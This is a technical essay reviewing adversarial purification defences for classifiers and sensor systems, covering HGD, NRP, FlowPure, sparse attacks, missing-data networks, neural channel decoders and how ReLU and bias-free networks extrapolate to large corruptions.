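*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) showed that HGD fails when attacked directly. Athalye and Carlini treated the purifier and classifier as one network and ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on it. PGD takes repeated steps along the gradient and returns to the permitted range after each one, much like the clipping in NRP's training attack. This standard attack was enough because HGD uses no randomness and has an ordinary gradient. With changes of at most 4/255, the smaller of the two sizes in Liao and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell to 0%. The attack could also make the classifier output any label the attacker chose, with 100% success.

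This failure occurred well inside the bound that HGD was trained on, so unfamiliar attack size can't explain it. The attack's target was unfamiliar, because Liao and colleagues had computed every training attack against classifiers alone, without accounting for the purifier's behaviour. For future work, they suggested generating the attacks during training.

Naseer and colleagues tested NRP in a gray-box setting by building two substitute purifiers with different architectures and running a ten-step attack through each. Across six classifiers, the attack succeeded 16.1% to 29.7% of the time with NRP in place, compared with 47.7% to 77.9% for the corresponding attack without a purifier.

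Those figures are weak evidence of how NRP would fare against an attacker who has its weights. As the paper describes it, NRP is, like HGD, an ordinary network with a usable gradient, so the attack that broke HGD would apply unchanged and would probably succeed far more often than 29.7% of the time. A ten-step attack is also rather weak. Wang and colleagues successfully transferred attacks between purifiers, which is another reason not to rely on the substitute test.

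In *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, Sivamani (2019) trains a denoising autoencoder with a loss on VGG features, similar to NRP's loss, and argues that the extra network makes the system very hard to attack end to end. This seems wrong, because VGG is needed only to compute the loss during training. The deployed system contains just the autoencoder and the classifier, and an attacker can compute gradients through both.

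### Where the small bound enters

NRP's training attack enforces the bound that Liu and colleagues objected to in a separate clipping step. Deleting that step wouldn't produce a structured attack, because the attack would still change every pixel. Each step moves a pixel by κ, so no pixel could end up more than Tκ from its starting point after T steps. To train on compromised sensors, the defender has to replace the whole procedure with one that chooses some blocks and overwrites them.

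The bound strongly affects what the network can learn, because every received value in the training pairs is within ε of the true one and is therefore good evidence about it. If each of the five temperature sensors is off by at most one degree, averaging their readings is a good purifier, because the average is also off by at most one degree. The median has the same guarantee, but the average is a little more accurate for most kinds of random error, so training on small errors does not favour the median. But when the readings are (20, 20, 20, 900, −7), the median is 20 and the average is 190.6. A purifier that performed almost perfectly in training could be useless here, because no training example rewarded it for ignoring a sensor.

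HGD's architecture rests on a similar assumption. Subtracting a predicted correction makes sense if h is already close to l, since the network can leave most of the image alone and predict only a small difference. If a sensor that should read 20 sends 9 million, the network has to predict a correction of 8,999,980, and an error of one part in a million puts the result off by 9 degrees. It would be much easier to discard the reading and estimate the temperature from the other sensors. NRP avoids this difficulty because it has no direct path from input to output. However, both networks are built from convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring entries in a vector of phone and watch features may be unrelated, so a purifier for that system would need a different design.

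The loss formulas don't contain ε, but they work smoothly because the errors are small. If a purifier starts out by roughly copying its input, a pixel that is wrong by 255 contributes about 250 times as much to a squared loss as one that is wrong by 16. A sensor reading of 9 million would dominate the loss for its entire training batch. The defender would have to rescale or cap the inputs, or use a loss that grows more slowly. NRP's feature loss also needs a network like VGG that already extracts useful features from clean data, and such networks are common for photographs but rare for accelerometer data.

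HGD's loss on the classifier's logits may suit structured attacks better than a pixel loss, which penalises the purifier for failing to restore blocks that nothing could recover. The logit loss avoids this penalty if the remaining blocks still determine the label. The drawback is that the purifier's output may be far from the clean features, so a second system that uses the same features might not benefit from it.

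Finally, the bound also limits the attacks used in testing. Liao and colleagues tested at 4/255 and 16/255, and Naseer and colleagues at up to 16/255. Researchers have since made the bound part of how they define the problem. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) defines an attacked image as one within distance ε of the original, and requires a purifier to restore the classifier's prediction on such images while leaving it unchanged on clean ones. This definition doesn't cover stickers, so a purifier could meet it and still fail against all of them.

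### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

*FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative recent example. It moves an attacked image to a clean one along a straight line in ten small steps. In training, the network receives a random point on the line between an attacked image h and its clean version l, and learns to predict the direction l − h. Since this direction is −e, the negative of the perturbation, the method is HGD's idea of predicting the noise, spread over several steps. Training draws the attack bound ε at random between 0 and 0.05 (about 13/255), so that the purifier also learns to leave nearly clean images alone.

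Collaert and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives results for the version trained on PGD attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy with FlowPure |
|---|---|
| None | 96.0% |
| PGD on the classifier alone, each pixel bounded | 92.2% |
| Self-tuning PGD on the classifier alone, each pixel bounded | 92.1% |
| Self-tuning PGD on the classifier alone, total length bounded | 16.4% |
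| Square attack on the classifier alone, each pixel bounded | 65.0% |
| DiffHammer, on the whole pipeline | 1.2% |

The undefended classifier scored 95.8% on clean images and 0.04% under the attack FlowPure was trained on. FlowPure recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on clean images, while HGD and NRP both lost some clean accuracy.

The drop from 92.1% to 16.4% is more worrying for using such a purifier against patches or sensor attacks. The two attacks use the same method, and neither accounts for the purifier. The training attacks limited the change to every pixel equally, whereas the other attack limits only the total length of the change (the ℓ2 norm), so it can alter some pixels more than others. That difference is modest compared with overwriting a whole region. The Square attack, which searches for damaging changes in square areas rather than following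 a gradient, also lowered accuracy substantially while keeping to the per-pixel bound. A version of FlowPure trained only on random noise stayed close to 89% on all attacks that ignored the purifier, so the weakness seems to come from training on one kind of attack rather than from the network.

The 1.2% in the last row shows a much newer design failing as HGD did. DiffHammer is an adaptive attack that computes gradients through the purifier, here with changes of at most 8/255. Collaert and colleagues accept that no purifier in their comparison is useful against such an attacker. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who don't know about the purifier, because many systems use publicly available classifiers and attackers often prepare their attacks on those. Athalye and Carlini argue instead that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.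 Their view seems closer to the truth for compromised agents, because a company that supplies features to a joint model is a participant in the system and may well know how the system cleans its inputs.

One response is to train the purifier against attacks on the whole pipeline, as ADBM (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does. It starts from a diffusion model, which cleans an image by adding random noise and then removing it, and fine-tunes the model on attacks designed to fool the classifier even after purification. In Collaert and colleagues' tests under DiffHammer, ADBM averaged 32.4% accuracy, while DiffPure, a similar purifier without that training, averaged 40.6%. This gives little support to the idea that training on adaptive attacks is enough to fix this family of purifiers, though it is only one comparison and ADBM's training attacks were short, at three steps each.

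The purifier can amplify small errors just as the classifier does. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied masked autoencoders, which hide some patches of an image and rebuild them from the visible ones. For clean images, the network relied mainly on similar patches. After an attack too small to see, it gave heavy weight to distant, dissimilar patches and reconstructed the image poorly. Their defence adjusts each incoming image to reduce this distortion, and a stronger version also fine-tunes the network with a classification loss. Rebuilding a region overwritten by a structured attack also depends on drawing on similar patches, so an attacker who could add a little noise everywhere as well as an adversarial patch might stop the network from rebuilding the covered region.

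### More attack types and larger budgets

Several purifiers have trained on a wider range of attacks, but those attacks all share one corruption pattern, in which every pixel can change. *Trans-defense* (2025) trained a transformer-based denoiser and tested it on four such attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and two other multi-step versions. Its training budgets were large, with ε = 0.3 (about 77/255) for handwritten digits and 0.15 for CIFAR-10, although the tests used smaller ones. HGD's competition entry trained on 14 attacks of this kind, mostly multi-step attacks on groups of classifiers.

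In *AdvFilter*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the clearest evidence on the effect of larger attack budgets. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs at twelve strengths, from ε = 0.0001 to ε = 0.5, where 1 is the full range of pixel values. Their purifier predicts a separate filter for each pixel and replaces the pixel with a weighted combination of the pixels in its neighbourhood. The attacks targeted only the classifier.

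| Training attacks | Clean | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 91.3% | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All twelve strengths | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 10.8% | 27.8% |
| Strongest attacks only | 79.1% | 69.4% | 52.5% | 4.8% | 0.1% |

The purifier trained on attacks of every strength was nearly useless at ε = 0.01, which is less than 3/255, even though its training set included similar attacks. Huang, Guo and colleagues suspect that weak and strong attacks are easy to recognise but those in between are hard to tell apart from either, so the network applies the wrong filter. Training on strong attacks alone helped a great deal with moderate ones but, oddly, did almost nothing for the strong attacks themselves. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 points compared with using no purifier. The researchers then combined two decoders, one for each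 kind of training, with another network setting how much of each to use. This reached 92.3% on clean images, but only 29.5% at ε = 0.003 and 3.4% at ε = 0.01.

A purifier trained on strong attacks may still fail on weaker ones, and adding strong attacks to its training set can make it worse on clean inputs. A defender who trains on structured attacks should expect to tune the mix of clean, mild and severe examples, and should report accuracy on each separately.

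There is also a limit to how far ε can usefully be raised when the attacker can change every pixel. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can move every pixel to the middle of its range, turning any photograph into the same flat grey, from which no purifier can recover anything. A patch attacker can make larger changes, such as turning black pixels white, but only inside the patch. Training on dense attacks with a larger ε prepares a purifier for inputs where every pixel is unreliable, but never shows it inputs where most pixels are unchanged and a few are useless.

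## Whether one network can handle corruption patterns it never saw in training

When there are billions of possible corruption patterns, even a purifier trained on structured attacks can be trained on only a tiny fraction of them. Liu and colleagues gave this as one reason to doubt that a purifier could work. Their argument holds for a network that memorises a separate repair for each pattern, but not for one that learns a single rule covering all of them.

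### A median network for five sensors

Suppose again that five sensors report the temperature of one room and an attacker controls two of them. There are ten possible corruption patterns, one for each pair of sensors. A lookup table would need an entry for each pattern, such as "if sensors 2 and 4 are corrupt, copy sensor 1", and a way to tell which entry applies. The median needs neither, because when three of the five readings are equal, the middle one in sorted order is always one of those three. For example, the median of (20, 900, 20, −7, 20) is 20, and it stays 20 wherever the 900 and the −7 appear.

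A small neural network can compute the median exactly. Most networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One such unit is enough to put two numbers in order. With r = ReLU(b − a),

max(a, b) = a + r and min(a, b) = b − r.

If a is 20 and b is 35, then r is 15, the maximum is 35 and the minimum is 20. Nine of these comparisons, made in a fixed order, sort any five numbers, and the third number is the median. A network with 59 ReLU units in five layers is enough to make these comparisons and carry each number from one layer to the next.

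The network size needed grows much more slowly than the number of corruption patterns. A standard sorting network sorts up to 64 numbers with 543 comparisons. If fifty sensors all measure the same thing, a network of that size can undo all ten billion patterns in which ten sensors are corrupt.

This proves that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Suppose every training example corrupts two of sensors 1 to 4, which covers six of the ten patterns. A network that copies sensor 5 makes no errors in training but fails on the other four patterns. Training on nine of the ten patterns doesn't guarantee that the network learns the right rule either. If sensors 4 and 5 are never corrupt together in training, the network can output their shared value whenever they agree and take the median otherwise. It will be right on all nine patterns, but an attacker who sets both of those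 sensors to 35 will get an output of 35.

The right architecture can let a network handle corruption patterns it never saw in training. If swapping two readings never changes the network's output, then learning one two-sensor pattern is as good as learning all ten, because swaps can turn each pattern into any other. This only makes sense if the sensors are interchangeable, unlike a microphone and an accelerometer. Convolutional networks treat different positions in an image in much the same way, so a purifier that has learned to repair a patch in one place may be able to repair it elsewhere.

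### Learning to handle missing features

Missing data provide the clearest evidence that a network can learn from a small fraction of the patterns. With d features, each present or missing, there are 2^d patterns, and the best way to predict from the available features can differ for each one. In *NeuMiss networks*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020) designed a network that shares its weights across all the patterns. They report that it needs on the order of d² training samples, whereas methods that learn each pattern separately need on the order of 2^d.

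They start from a case with a known best answer. The features follow a Gaussian distribution, and the quantity to predict is a linear function of the complete features plus noise. If the chance of a feature being missing doesn't depend on the missing values, the best estimate of the missing features is

μ_mis + Σ_mis,obs (Σ_obs)⁻¹ (x_obs − μ_obs).

Here "obs" marks the observed features, "mis" marks the missing ones, μ contains the averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of features varies together. The formula shifts the guesses for the missing features based on how far the observed features are from their averages.

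Most of this is easy to share between patterns, since each one just uses different entries of the same μ and Σ. The exception is the inverse of Σ_obs, because the inverses for different patterns have no simple relation to one another. Le Morvan and colleagues therefore approximate the inverse in steps:

S_new = (I − Σ_obs) S_old + I,

where I is the identity matrix. In the simplest case, Σ_obs is a single number, say 0.5, whose inverse is 2. Starting from 1, the steps give 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. The method converges if the eigenvalues of Σ are all below 1, which rescaling the data can ensure, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

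Each step only multiplies a vector by Σ_obs, the full matrix Σ with the rows and columns of the missing features set to zero. Multiplying by Σ gives the same result if the vector's entries for the missing features are set to zero before and after the multiplication. Each layer of the network can therefore use the same weight matrix for every pattern and multiply by the mask, a vector of zeros and ones that marks the missing features. A pattern that never occurred in training only changes which entries are set to zero.

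In one experiment, Le Morvan and colleagues used 100,000 samples with 20 features and half of the values missing at random. There are 1,048,576 possible patterns of missing values, so at least nine tenths of them never appeared. Adding layers improved NeuMiss's predictions but not those of an ordinary ReLU network given the same mask. However, NeuMiss needs on the order of d² samples for d features, with a sizeable constant. It worked well with more than about ten samples per weight, and a single layer has 2,500 weights when there are 50 features. With 50 features and 20,000 training samples, it overfitted and did slightly worse than an ordinary network.

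The network also did well when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. This is encouraging because attackers choose their targets deliberately. However, values went missing in the same way in training and testing, and an attacker needn't follow the pattern in the training data.

Real features are rarely Gaussian or linearly related to a label. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Deep learning with missing data*, replace those assumptions with a weaker one, that the patterns of missing features fall into groups within which the best prediction rule is the same or nearly so. In their main example, the label depends only on the first of d features, so the 2^d patterns fall into just two groups, depending on whether the first feature is present.

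Their pattern-embedded network has three parts. The first is a network that processes the features, with the gaps filled by any standard method. The second compresses the mask into a few numbers, three in their example, and the third combines the two results into a prediction. The compression lets the network treat two masks alike if they have the same effect on the answer, even when they differ in nearly every position. Ma and colleagues prove that, for typical problems, the error falls with more data about as fast as it would if the groups of equivalent masks were known in advance.

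Ma and colleagues found that simply adding the mask to the input caused heavy overfitting with 1,000 samples and up to 50 features, and could be worse than leaving the mask out. When nearly every training example has its own pattern, a network can use the mask to memorise examples. A purifier given a list of suspect sensors could have the same problem.

Networks trained with random masking, such as the masked autoencoders that Dou and colleagues studied, have to handle far more patterns than this. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 × 16, and there are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to hide three quarters of them. If training draws a new mask for every image, practically every mask is new to the network, both during training and afterwards. The network therefore has to repair unfamiliar masks to learn the task.

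I think this refutes the counting argument as a general objection to learned repair. It leaves the question open for structured attacks, because all these networks receive the mask or can detect which patches are absent, so they can set a missing block to zero before it affects anything. An attacker doesn't supply a mask, and the false block may look normal.

### Error-correcting codes and errors at unknown positions

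Decoders for error-correcting codes have to work without a mask. In *On Deep Learning-Based Channel Decoding*, Gruber, Cammerer and colleagues (2017) tested whether a network can learn to decode codewords it never saw in training. Their codes turn 8 message bits into 16, so there are 256 codewords. Random noise then disturbs all 16 values, and a network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units estimates the original message.

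The study compared polar codes with random codes. A polar code builds each codeword from its message by repeating one simple step. The codewords of a random code were drawn at random, with the sole requirement that any two differ in more than two positions. The network was trained on some of the codewords, with fresh noise each time, and tested on the rest. It decoded unseen codewords of the polar code but failed on almost every unseen codeword of the random code. A random code has no rule to learn, so the codewords seen in training carry no information about the others.

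Later researchers have read the polar result in opposite ways. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning*, cite it as a failure because the network performed poorly on unseen codewords even after training on nearly 90% of all codewords. Gündüz, de Kerret and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning in the Air*, cite it as evidence that the network had learned the structure of decoding. Both readings have some basis, since the network learned part of the rule but matched the best possible decoder only after training on every codeword. Gruber and colleagues also found that larger networks lost the ability to handle unseen codewords, perhaps because they were large enough to memorise all the training codewords.

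This evidence is indirect for a purifier because the unseen items were clean vectors rather than corruption patterns, and the noise was mild and affected every position. A partly learned rule is also a bigger problem in security than in communications, since an attacker can look for the cases the network gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues had much more success by matching the network to the code. They used convolutional codes, in which an encoder with a short memory processes the message bit by bit. Their decoder is a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every position and passes information along the sequence in both directions. They trained it on 12,000 examples of 100 message bits each. It came close to the best possible error rate, and did so again on 10,000-bit messages without further training. Networks that read the sequence in only one direction did far worse, because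 the best decoding method needs information from both sides.

Kim and colleagues also tested errors that come closer to a structured attack. Besides the usual noise, each received value had a small chance of a much larger error, called a burst, and the decoder had no information about which values were affected. A standard decoder for turbo codes, which combine two convolutional codes, failed completely. After extra training on bursts, the neural decoder beat two hand-designed remedies at one burst strength and came close to the better of them at the others. When the researchers put a burst in the middle of a message, both decoders made errors there, but the neural decoder was less confident about them. The standard decoder's misplaced confidence spread the damage to other bits in later rounds.

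One network can therefore handle large errors at varying positions without being given those positions. However, the bursts were random, and the code had redundancy designed to handle such errors.

Recent decoders build more of the code's structure into the network. Many codes have parity checks, each of which requires a particular group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The classical method, belief propagation, passes estimates between the bits and the checks. A learned version puts trainable weights on those messages and reduces to the classical method when every weight is 1. According to *Adaptive Learned Belief Propagation for Decoding Error-Correcting Codes* (2025), the learned version beats the classical method for blocks of up to about 1,000 bits, but generalises poorly when the required error rate is very low, because training then takes too many examples.

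Fully connected networks such as Gruber and colleagues' scale badly to longer codes. *Interplay Between Belief Propagation and Transformer* (2025) reports that transformers given the code's structure perform about as well as classical belief propagation. *Scalable Mamba-Based Message-Passing Neural Decoder for Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) describes transformers as a strong baseline for short codes and proposes a design that needs less memory, because existing neural decoders become infeasible for long codes. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between a decoder's training and true error rates. This limit concerns average performance under random noise, so it wouldn't cover an attacker who picks the worst case.

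Training on a tiny sample of the possibilities is now normal in this field. *Beyond Varshamov-Tenengolts Codes* (2026), for example, trains a transformer on 240,000 samples per code length to correct inserted and deleted bits in words of 64 or 128 bits. These decoders have the advantage of known parity checks. A defender with a phone and a watch has no known equivalent relating accelerometer data to microphone data, so the purifier has to learn the relationship from clean data.

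### Training against attackers who choose the positions

The closest test with a real attacker comes from adversarial training of classifiers. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) developed an attack that changes only a few pixels but can give them any legal value. It keeps a score for every pixel and changes the ones with the highest scores. At each step it uses the gradient to update both the scores and the new pixel values. If the selection stops changing before the attack succeeds, it draws new scores at random.

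The tests used CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels, and attacked 20 pixels per image. There are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose those 20 pixels. The strongest test combined Sparse-PGD with a random-search attack. Under this test, an ordinary classifier had 0% accuracy, and classifiers trained on small changes to every pixel had between 5% and 7%. Two classifiers trained on Sparse-PGD reached 36.2% and 61.7%. The better one, which also learned to give similar predictions for clean and attacked versions of an image, had 89.8% accuracy on clean images.

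Even with a hundred passes through the 50,000 training images and 20 attack steps per image, a classifier's training would cover at most 10⁸ corruption patterns. The classifier must therefore have learned something that carries over to patterns outside its training, and it did so without information about which pixels were corrupted.

The same experiments show how this can fail. Zhong and Liu used small patches to attack the classifier trained on scattered pixels, then compared it with classifiers trained on patches of the same size and number.

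| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Number of patterns | Ordinary classifier | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scattered pixels | about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ | 0.0% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Two 3 × 3 patches | about 400,000 | 1.7% | 46.7% | 72.3% |
| One 5 × 5 patch | 784 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 55.9% |

The number of possible patterns does not reliably predict how hard they are to handle. A single 5 × 5 patch has only 784 possible positions, few enough to train on all of them many times, but the classifier trained on such patches did worse than the one given scattered corrupted pixels, which can form 5.5 × 10⁴¹ patterns. A patch removes the nearby pixels that would have helped to fill the gap, whereas a scattered corrupted pixel usually has intact neighbours.

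The drop from 61.7% to 26.7% is more troubling, because patches were within the training attack's limits. The training attack could change up to 120 pixels anywhere in the image, and a 5 × 5 patch has only 25. But an attack that scores pixels one by one will almost never select a solid square. The classifier learned to handle the patterns that the training attack tended to produce, which were only some of those it was allowed to produce.

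Attacks on a whole row of pixels resemble a compromised agent more closely, since rows are fixed groups that don't overlap. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, an attack on one row cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 5.2%. A classifier trained on scattered pixels scored 65.8%, and one trained on rows scored 76.6%. However, the rows above and below a corrupted row contain much of the same information, while the other sensors on a phone probably share less with a corrupted sensor.

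The quality of the training attack matters a great deal. Zhong and Liu also tested a classifier trained on an older attack that changes a few pixels. It scored 56.0% against that attack and 2.4% against the combined one. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried to save time by cutting Sparse-PGD from 20 steps to one. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 90.4% of images under the one-step attack and none under the combined attack.

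They traced the failure to the choice of pixels. Scaling down the one-step perturbations never reduced accuracy below 69.1%, so the classifier wasn't merely tuned to one size of change. The stronger attack changed very different pixels from the one-step attack. Training is also less stable than for small dense attacks, because a slight change in the network's weights can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging, which abruptly changes the direction of training.

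Zhong and colleagues smoothed the training by replacing fixed labels with softer ones based partly on the network's own earlier predictions, balancing the errors on clean and attacked images, and adding random noise. One-step training then reached 63.0% under the combined attack, in 50 minutes instead of more than five hours. With 20 steps, similar changes gave 65.5%. This is encouraging for training a purifier on hidden patterns, since a fast attack can be enough if the rest of the training is right.

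Such attacks may be easier to detect than to repair. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detection method studied mainly on dense attacks, also detected nearly all Sparse-PGD attacks on 10 to 100 pixels. But detecting that an input is corrupt doesn't identify which pixels to ignore.

### Building and testing a purifier for unseen patterns

Those defences are all classifiers, and no well-known experiment seems to train a purifier on some patterns of corrupt blocks and test it on others. The closest work may be *VFLIP* (2024), a defence for vertical federated learning that combines identification with purification. It targets backdoors, which an attacker plants during training and triggers later.

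The indirect evidence still helps predict when a purifier is likely to cope with new patterns. The most favourable case is a system in which the same relation holds between many blocks, such as a row of similar temperature probes or a series of readings over time, because the network can learn the relation once and apply it everywhere. Ten different sensors on a phone and a watch are a less favourable case, but there may still be far fewer relations than patterns. If the network only needs to know how each pair of agents is related, as in the Gaussian case, a hundred agents give it 4,950 pairs to learn, while there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten corrupt agents. Every clean example contains information about all the pairs.

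The network should use the same weights for every pattern and be able to switch a block off completely. NeuMiss does this by multiplying by a mask. A purifier without a mask could estimate one by guessing the clean features, reducing the weight of blocks that disagree with the guess, and repeating this a fixed number of times. A large fully connected network without this structure is the most likely to memorise its training patterns.

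During training, the defender should draw a new corruption pattern for each example and give every group of agents the attacker might control a chance of being chosen. The damaging groups may be rare, so the training attack should search for them as well as choosing groups at random. It should also include agents that give matching false reports, like the two sensors that both report 35 degrees.

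With ten agents and up to three attackers, a defender can test whether the purifier generalises to unseen corruption patterns. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, the defender removes from training the nine patterns in which both are corrupt (the pair itself and the eight triples that contain it), trains on the other 166, and then attacks with the two agents working together. If accuracy is much lower on the missing patterns, the purifier has learned to rely on pairs of agents that were never corrupt together in training. A defender with ten agents can fix this by training on all 175 patterns, but the same design would be a poor choice for a hundred agents, because most groups will never appear in training.

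## Whether one network can handle corruptions larger than any in training

A purifier trains on corruptions up to some size, but an attacker who controls a sensor can always send a larger one. The network that computes the median of five sensors outputs 20 whether a false reading is 900 or 9 million. A finite network can therefore withstand corruptions of any size, but a trained one will do so only if it behaves correctly far outside its training data.

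### What universal approximation theorems guarantee

Universal approximation theorems are a common reason for believing that a network can learn almost any task. They guarantee that for any continuous function and any desired accuracy, some large enough network matches the function that closely on a compact set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this restriction to compact sets means, in practice, that the inputs have a size limit fixed in advance. The guarantee usually can't be extended to all possible inputs.

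If the defender fixes the limit at 1,000 degrees, the theorems don't cover a reading of 1,001. In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, van Nuland (2023) points out that errors beyond the limit could grow exponentially with the size of the input, or faster. He also proves that networks can match some functions everywhere, including every continuous function that shrinks to zero for large inputs. A purifier's target isn't one of these, because it should return 20 however large the false reading is. The theorems therefore don't settle whether a purifier can handle unbounded corruption.

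### What a ReLU network does as a corruption grows

Suppose the received vector is l + te, where the direction e stays fixed and t grows. A ReLU unit in the first layer outputs

ReLU(a · l + b + t(a · e)),

where a contains its weights and b is an added constant. The expression in brackets changes steadily with t, so it crosses zero at most once. After that, the unit's output is either zero or a straight line in t. Once every unit in the first layer has settled, the second layer receives straight lines and the same argument applies to it. The network has finitely many units, so beyond some value of t

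P(l + te) = p + tv,

where p and v are fixed vectors. The error grows in proportion to t unless the slope v is zero. To keep the error bounded, the network needs a slope of exactly zero in every direction the attacker can use.

Even a slope close to zero can produce large errors when the corruption is large enough. Suppose the training attacks put a sensor off by up to 100 degrees, and the purifier passes on a thousandth of that error. Its output is wrong by at most 0.1 degrees in training, but a reading of 9 million would shift the output by about 9,000 degrees. Ordinary training does little to remove such a small slope, because the slope barely affects the training loss.

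Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a trained ReLU network becomes almost perfectly linear very soon after the input leaves the training range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Exactness at Inference*. A ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, so at x = 100 it gives about 591 instead of 10,000. A network trained on |x| continues correctly, because |x| consists of two straight lines and the training range includes the bend between them.

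A good purifier can also be piecewise linear, as the median is, but its training data must cover every place where the pieces meet. If the right rule is to trust a sensor that is off by less than 50 degrees and ignore it beyond that, training on errors of up to 30 degrees doesn't show the network when to start ignoring it. The training data must also cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues showed that a network learning even a simple linear function can extrapolate badly when one input stays constant during training. A sensor that is never corrupted in training could cause a similar problem.

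Xu and colleagues had more success on tasks such as finding shortest paths through a graph when they built suitable operations into the network. Sorting and clipping are obvious operations to build into a purifier.

Layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a set of values and divides by their spread, keeps some networks' outputs from growing without limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in very wide networks, one such layer keeps the output bounded however far the input is from the training data. But a bounded output can still be useless. If four sensors read 20 degrees and a fifth reads 9 million, normalising the readings turns the four correct ones into almost exactly −0.5. The same would happen if the four sensors read 35 degrees, so the normalised values contain almost no information about the temperature.

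### Denoisers without added constants

Image denoisers have a similar problem with noise stronger than they were trained on. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues traced it to biases, the constants that networks add in each layer. For a given input y, a ReLU denoiser's output has the form Ay + b, where b is the combined effect of the biases. At noise levels within the training range, b was small, but beyond that range b grew sharply and performance collapsed.

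Their remedy was to remove every added constant. Since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any α ≥ 0, a ReLU network without constants satisfies

P(αy) = αP(y).

Scaling the input to the network P scales its output by the same factor. If l is the clean image and n is noise of a size seen in training, then P(l + 9n) = 9P(l/9 + n), so removing noise nine times stronger is the same task as removing familiar noise from a fainter image. The network can plausibly do this because a fainter image is still an image. This reasoning is less convincing for features such as the time of day, where dividing by nine changes the meaning.

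Mohan and colleagues tested four architectures. The standard version of each failed at noise levels not used in training, while the bias-free version still worked. Bias-free networks could handle noise more than ten times stronger than any in training. In *WINNet*, Huang and Dragotti (2021) give figures for one standard denoiser and its bias-free counterpart, both trained on noise with a standard deviation σ of up to 55 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The table converts their results on 68 photographs into a typical error per pixel.

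| Noise level σ | Error after standard denoiser | Error after bias-free denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9 | 9 |
| 45 | 12 | 12 |
| 65 | 18 | 14 |
| 85 | 40 | 16 |
| 145 | 74 | 20 |

The standard denoiser and the bias-free one, which has no additive constants, perform almost equally within the training range, but at σ = 145 the standard denoiser leaves nearly four times as much error. When Huang and Dragotti trained and tested at the same noise level, the bias-free network did slightly worse than the standard one. Their own design keeps adjustable thresholds, scales them with an estimate of the noise, and extrapolates about as well as the bias-free network.

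*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) confirms the effect in a modern network with only 0.82 million parameters. Markou trained the network on noise up to about σ = 64, and it still produced recognisable images at σ = 200, with a typical error of about 26. But Markou clipped noisy pixels to the legal range before passing them to the network. After clipping, the typical input error at σ = 200 is about 109, roughly twice the error at σ = 65, so the inputs were less far beyond the training range than the σ values imply.

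### Why this doesn't carry over to corrupt blocks

These experiments used random noise on every pixel. For a large corruption of a few blocks, the scaling property gives

P(l + te)/t = P(l/t + e).

As t grows, l/t shrinks to zero, and because the network is continuous, the right-hand side approaches P(e). If P(e) isn't zero, the output grows in proportion to the corruption. The purifier can therefore reject huge corruptions only if P(e) = 0 for every e that fits an allowed corruption pattern. This means it must output zero whenever the honest blocks are all zero, whatever the corrupt blocks contain.

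The median passes this test, since the median of (0, 0, 0, 900, −7) is 0. The average also has the scaling property, but it fails the test with an output of 178.6. The average still works very well against independent Gaussian noise on all five sensors, reducing the typical error by a factor of √5 at every noise level. A network trained on Gaussian noise could learn the average, extrapolate perfectly to stronger noise and still have no defence against one compromised sensor.

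A similar condition applies to ReLU networks with constants. When t is large, the constants matter as little as l does, so the slope v is the network's output for e with all its constants set to zero. Meeting the condition only keeps the error bounded. A network that always outputs zero also meets it, so the purifier must also learn to reconstruct clean data.

### Networks built from the steps of a recovery algorithm

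Another approach starts with an algorithm that already limits the effect of large errors. Many recovery algorithms repeat the same few steps until the answer stops changing. Unrolling such an algorithm means fixing the number of repetitions, treating each as a layer of a network, and learning a few settings from examples.

A small version for the five sensors starts with a guess x and repeatedly updates it:

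new x = x + the average of clip(hᵢ − x, −ζ, ζ).

Here hᵢ is the reading from sensor i, and clipping limits each sensor's influence to the threshold ζ. ReLU units can compute the clipping exactly, because clip(m, −ζ, ζ) = ReLU(m + ζ) − ReLU(m − ζ) − ζ.

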